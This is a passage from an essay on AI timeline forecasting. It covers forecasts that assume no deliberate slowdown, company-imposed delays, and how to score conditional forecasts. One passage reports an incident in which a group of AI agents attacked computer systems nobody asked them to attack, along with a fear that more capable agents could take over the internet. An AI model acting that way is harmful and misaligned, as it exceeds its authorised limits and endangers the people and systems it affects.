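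If Narayanan is right, capability and use depend on each other, as approval and readiness do for self-driving cars. A law that keeps AI out of hospitals would also slow its improvement at hospital work, so a forecaster who expected full capability by 2030 and wide use soon after the law changed would be too optimistic about both. If Cotra is right, AI could become very capable before most people have seen it do much. She worries that companies will at first use it mainly for their own research, leaving outsiders little warning. Narayanan said that evidence of AI companies handing broad decisions to AI internally would substantially change his views.

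Cotra also pointed out that the length of the lag depends on whose use of AI is being forecast. AI will take over the last human job only when the most cautious employers agree, and many of those are in medicine and law. The first seriously harmful use depends on the least cautious people, who won't seek a regulator's approval. A forecast of when most hospitals will rely on AI should therefore include a long lag, while a forecast of the first major AI-assisted attack may need hardly any. Narayanan answered that attacks can depend on hidden conditions too. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials as well as instructions, and suppliers can check who is ordering the materials.

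## State what an AI forecast assumes, and score it

A drone company that writes "once the regulator approves" assumes that approval will come. Similarly, people who forecast how soon AI will reach a given level of ability often assume that there will be no *deliberate slowdown*, a choice by governments or companies to develop or release AI later than they could. If there is one, their dates no longer hold.

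### What prominent forecasters set aside

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on when AI would transform the economy, based on how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do so. Her central estimate was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. She wrote that she had not tried to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research", so the report gives no probability for such events.

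In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI research. The respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance that, "if science continues undisrupted", machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The result doesn't include an estimate of how likely science is to continue undisrupted.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. They all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive that year, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A company with such a system would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They state the assumption of no slowdown in the first forecast but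 not in the second, and neither sentence includes a probability that it will hold.

All three phrases are hard to apply. If rapid AI progress leads Congress to restrict AI, the law is not exogenous, since AI progress caused it. A two-year ban on training the largest models would leave most of science undisrupted. And a reader can't tell whether a "substantial" slowdown means a delay of a month or a year.

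Some forecasters set aside a technical possibility instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how the length of tasks that AI can complete will increase if growth in computing power slows, "conditional on no software-only singularity". In a software-only singularity, AI would improve its own algorithms so quickly that progress would accelerate sharply without extra computing power. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues consult assumes that this singularity will happen, and predicts superintelligence in about a year. Both forecasts could be right under their own assumptions, so anyone who wants a single date also needs a probability for the singularity.

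Other forecasters do count regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included it in their ten factors, and Scott Alexander included it in his Astral Codex Ten estimate of the diffusion gap. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

The AI Futures Project has also published a scenario that assumes a slowdown. In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance. Timewell, a less direct source, reports 3–15%.

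| Forecast | What it assumes about slowdowns | Probability of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | No outside event halts AI research | None |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | Science continues undisrupted | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, for 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | None in the headline forecast |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | No derailment by regulation | 70% |
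| *AI 2040* | The US and China agree to slow down | 5–20% for this plan or a similar one |

The 5–20% figure can't fill the gap in the forecast for 2027 because it covers only one kind of slowdown. A company's own pause or a purely American law could also count as a slowdown. The interview also discusses a president making the decision in 2028 or 2029, after the forecast's deadline.

### Barnett's objection

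Matthew Barnett argued in response to Cotra's 2022 update that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast that set regulation aside will look bad, because it will have left out one of the main things that determined when AI arrived.

Barnett gave several reasons to take a long delay seriously. Cars, electricity and computers spread with few rules at first, but governments have kept nuclear power and human cloning under tight control. Governments can easily find and regulate the multibillion-dollar factories that make advanced chips. In 2020, governments restricted most social and business life within weeks because they thought the pandemic was a big enough threat. Critics replied that people may not take AI seriously until it is too late, and that pandemic restrictions soon faded. Barnett answered that rules on manufacturing have probably lasted longer.

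The length of the delay depends on the rule. Suppose that AI's abilities depend only on computing power, and that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates its sales recently have. A tax that doubled the price of chips would halve what developers could buy, a loss that growth would make up in about nine months. Controls that cut computing power by 99% would cause a delay of about five years. A 20-year delay would require something close to a lasting ban, though *AI 2040* shows that some forecasters consider a ten-year delay plausible enough to aim for.

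Barnett accepted that a forecast isn't misleading if the forecaster says plainly that it is conditional. A doctor who estimates how fast a tumor will grow without treatment isn't wrong if the patient then has surgery. The patient needs an estimate that leaves out the surgery to decide whether to have it. Similarly, a legislator deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if nobody does. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in AI development, brought forecasters and AI specialists together for this purpose. They combined scenarios with probabilities to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI.

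This defense works only if readers see the condition. The full title of the post by Lifland and colleagues ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which states the forecast without any condition. Someone who reads only the title, or hears about it from a friend, won't know that the forecast depends on what governments and companies choose to do.

A student choosing a career needs the flat forecast, which also allows for a slowdown. Suppose that "likely" means 0.6, that a substantial slowdown has a 0.15 chance of happening in time to matter, and that a superhuman AI researcher would still have a 0.2 chance of arriving in 2027 if it did:

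(0.85 × 0.6) + (0.15 × 0.2) = 0.54

The assumption changes the forecast by only six points here, because governments have little time to act before the end of 2027. It matters more in a long forecast. Suppose AI has a 0.9 chance of reaching some milestone by 2045 without a slowdown and 0.4 with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 0.5. The overall forecast is then 0.65, so assuming no slowdown raises it by 25 points. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against Cotra's date than against one a year away.

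### When companies slow themselves down

AI companies made several such choices in late 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research on making AI more capable.

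In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would change the dates. The table gives medians, and the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
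| 60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when training starts the company will have better methods than it had in November. The waiting periods have more effect, presumably because they apply to every new model and delay the AI that speeds up the research.

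Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead but hardly change when the world first gets a dangerous AI. If three companies would reach a milestone in June, August and October, and the first waits six months, the second still reaches it in August, only two months after the original date.

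In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October, after the model fell short in safety tests. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers had to wait for a new model, but a company may still be able to use what it learned from a model it shelved, so shelving a release may have little effect on when more capable AI is developed.

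Forecasters should treat these choices like the drone company's three setbacks, as possible delays to compare with the time left before the deadline. A three-day delay would make the forecast for 2027 fail only if the system would otherwise have arrived in the last three days of the year. A rule requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research could make the forecast fail if the system was otherwise expected after about October.

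It can also be hard to tell whether a slowdown is real, because outsiders can't easily see what a company would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

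A slowdown is more likely if people believe that AI is about to become dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet, and he gave this as a reason to slow down. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its training.

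His forecast covers March to September 2027. If nothing like what he predicts happens by then, he may have been wrong about how fast AI was advancing, or companies may have prevented it by acting on warnings like his. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what people choose to do. If so, a forecaster who estimates the danger also has to predict how people will respond to the estimate.

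Lifland and colleagues are in the same position, because they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and then immediately call for companies to pause or substantially slow down. If they persuade enough people, the condition of their forecast will not be met, and nobody will find out whether they were right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and also notes that the timelines will lengthen if companies or governments act together.

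A forecast of rapid AI progress can also speed that progress up. Investors may respond by putting more money into AI, and a company that expects its rivals to succeed in 2027 may hurry. So a forecaster can't assume that publishing an alarming date will make the forecast less likely to come true.

Forecasters can still learn from a warning that people act on if it includes a prediction that can be checked earlier. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's estimate is rough,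 and METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. But if the estimate is about right, the model's forecasts were far too conservative, and Lifland and colleagues learned this before any slowdown could obscure the error.

The same group had earlier checked its 2027 scenario by comparing actual progress with the pace it had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of that pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. This percentage is more informative than a true-or-false verdict because it shows the direction and size of the error. It doesn't give a single revised date, because the pace can change.

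### How to score a conditional forecast

Before scoring a forecast, someone has to decide what would count as the outcome. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean by an AI "timeline", from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. The condition needs the same care. For a forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown before 2028, the forecaster could say that the condition fails if either of these happens first:

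- the US government bars companies from training or using their most capable new models for at least 90 days;
- at least two of the three largest American developers publicly stop training such models for at least 90 days.

Under this rule, the condition still holds despite Anthropic's six-week delay. The word "first" also means that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in June 2027 and the government imposes a pause in July, the forecast was right. The forecaster should also name a judge in advance, because Tetlock found that experts are more likely to question the conditions after their forecasts have failed.

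If the condition fails, the judge cancels the question. If it holds, the judge can use the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = (probability − result)²

The result counts as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully certain but wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster makes five predictions of the form "If the FDA approves this AI product, at least 100 hospitals will be using it three years later."

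| Product | Probability if approved | Approved? | 100 hospitals? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | Yes | No | 0.49 |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| D | 0.8 | No | No | Canceled |
| E | 0.9 | No | No | Canceled |

The three remaining scores average 0.22, slightly better than answering 0.5 every time. But suppose the forecaster also gave each product a 0.9 chance of approval. Those five forecasts score 0.01 three times and 0.81 twice, an average of 0.33, which is worse than answering 0.5. If a product can't reach 100 hospitals without approval, each flat forecast is the two probabilities multiplied together, and the scores for those forecasts average 0.36. Canceling the questions about D and E hid the forecaster's biggest mistake, which was expecting those products to be approved.

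Cancellation also removes an unrepresentative group of products. The FDA may have rejected D and E because they didn't work well, in which case hospitals would probably have avoided them even with approval. A company may also not apply for approval because it knows its product isn't ready, as seems to have happened with Tesla in California. The forecaster's score then covers only the most promising products. So forecasters should publish three probabilities (for the condition, the outcome given the condition, and the outcome overall), and judges should score each one.

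### Why a conditional price can mislead

In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition isn't met, as in de Finetti's bet. The vitamin D example in the first section showed that such prices can reflect a shared cause instead of the condition's effect. When the condition is a slowdown in AI, the prices can even imply an effect in the wrong direction.

Suppose AI is now equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. Governments are more likely to slow it down on the fast path, because they see more alarming results. On either path, a slowdown takes 20 percentage points off the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the deadline.

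| | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of the AI without a slowdown | Chance of the AI with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Slow path | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Out of 1,000 such worlds, governments slow AI down in 350, and 300 of those are on the fast path. The AI arrives in 215 of the 350, or 61%. In the other 650 worlds, most of which are on the slow path, it arrives in 315, or 48%. Well-informed traders would therefore set the price at 61 cents with a slowdown and 48 cents without one. A legislator who compared these prices would conclude that slowing AI down makes it arrive sooner, although in this example it always makes arrival less likely.

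A forecast that assumes no slowdown has a related problem, because the assumption can mean two things. If nobody were able to slow AI down, the AI would have a 60% chance of arriving, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. If people could slow it down but don't, the chance is 48%, because the absence of a slowdown is evidence that AI is on the slow path. The legislator needs the 60%, but a judge who cancels every question in which a slowdown occurs will score the forecaster against the 48%. Forecasters who write "assuming no slowdown" should say which they mean.

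One solution is to make the decision at random in a small share of cases and pay out bets only in those cases, so that the condition carries no information about the path. A company could do this when choosing between two advertising campaigns, but no government is likely to decide whether to pause AI by drawing lots. A market on an unlikely condition also attracts little research. If Congress has a 5% chance of passing a law, traders who study its effects carefully will usually just get their money back.

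### Are conditional forecasts accurate?

The evidence is limited. Metaculus has a long public record, but most of its questions are not conditional, and the site can score only one of the two questions in each conditional pair. If one in ten of the assumed conditions comes true, a researcher needs 1,000 conditional forecasts to get 100 that can be scored.

A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tested whether conditional forecasts can at least identify useful questions. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds about the danger from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, depending on how each question turned out. Measured by how much these forecasters expected the answers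 to change their minds, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But nobody can check those expectations against the outcome before 2100, and eight people is a small group.

A quicker test would be to ask the same forecasters for a new probability on the day a condition comes true and compare it with the one they gave in advance. Some answers should rise and others fall as other news arrives. If they fall on average, the forecasters had expected too much from the condition, and a researcher would know this years before the outcomes were due. For forecasts that assume regulatory approval, this would directly test whether people overrate its effect.

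### A vague forecast, rewritten

Consider the prediction "AI will take over radiology once regulators allow it." It gives no date, no probability and no definition of taking over, and nearly any result could be made to fit it. A forecaster could turn it into something that a judge can score, here with invented probabilities:

| Part | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Condition | By the end of 2029, the FDA authorizes software to issue final reports on ordinary chest X-rays without a doctor looking at them |
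| Probability of the condition | 0.4 |
| Outcome | By the end of 2032, software issues at least 10% of final chest X-ray reports in US hospitals this way |
| Lag after authorization | 10% chance of three years or less, 20% of four or less, 30% of five or less, and even odds of more than eight |
| Probability of the outcome given the condition | 0.18 |
| Overall probability of the outcome | 0.08 |

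The lag is long because, after authorization, Medicare's payment rule and malpractice insurers' exclusions would still apply, and hospitals would still have to buy the software. Most of the novel devices in the Medicare study described earlier had no coverage after three years, so a 10% chance of wide use within three years is not especially pessimistic.

The last two probabilities follow from the others. Suppose the 0.4 consists of a 0.1 chance of authorization at the end of 2027, 0.1 at the end of 2028 and 0.2 at the end of 2029, which leave five, four and three years before the deadline:

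(0.1 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.07

Dividing 0.07 by 0.4 gives the conditional probability, about 0.18. The overall probability is slightly higher than 0.07 because the FDA might authorize the software in 2030 and hospitals might adopt it very quickly. A 0.02 chance of success in the 60% of cases where the condition fails adds about 0.01.

Suppose the FDA authorizes the software at the end of 2028, and by the end of 2032 the software issues 3% of the reports. The forecast of authorization scores 0.36, because the forecaster thought authorization was less likely than not. The conditional forecast scores 0.03 and the overall forecast 0.01. Another forecaster who gave the outcome a 0.9 chance if the FDA authorized the software would score 0.81 on the conditional forecast. If the software reaches 10% in 2034, both forecasters should record a lag of about six years after authorization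 and use it in their next estimate.
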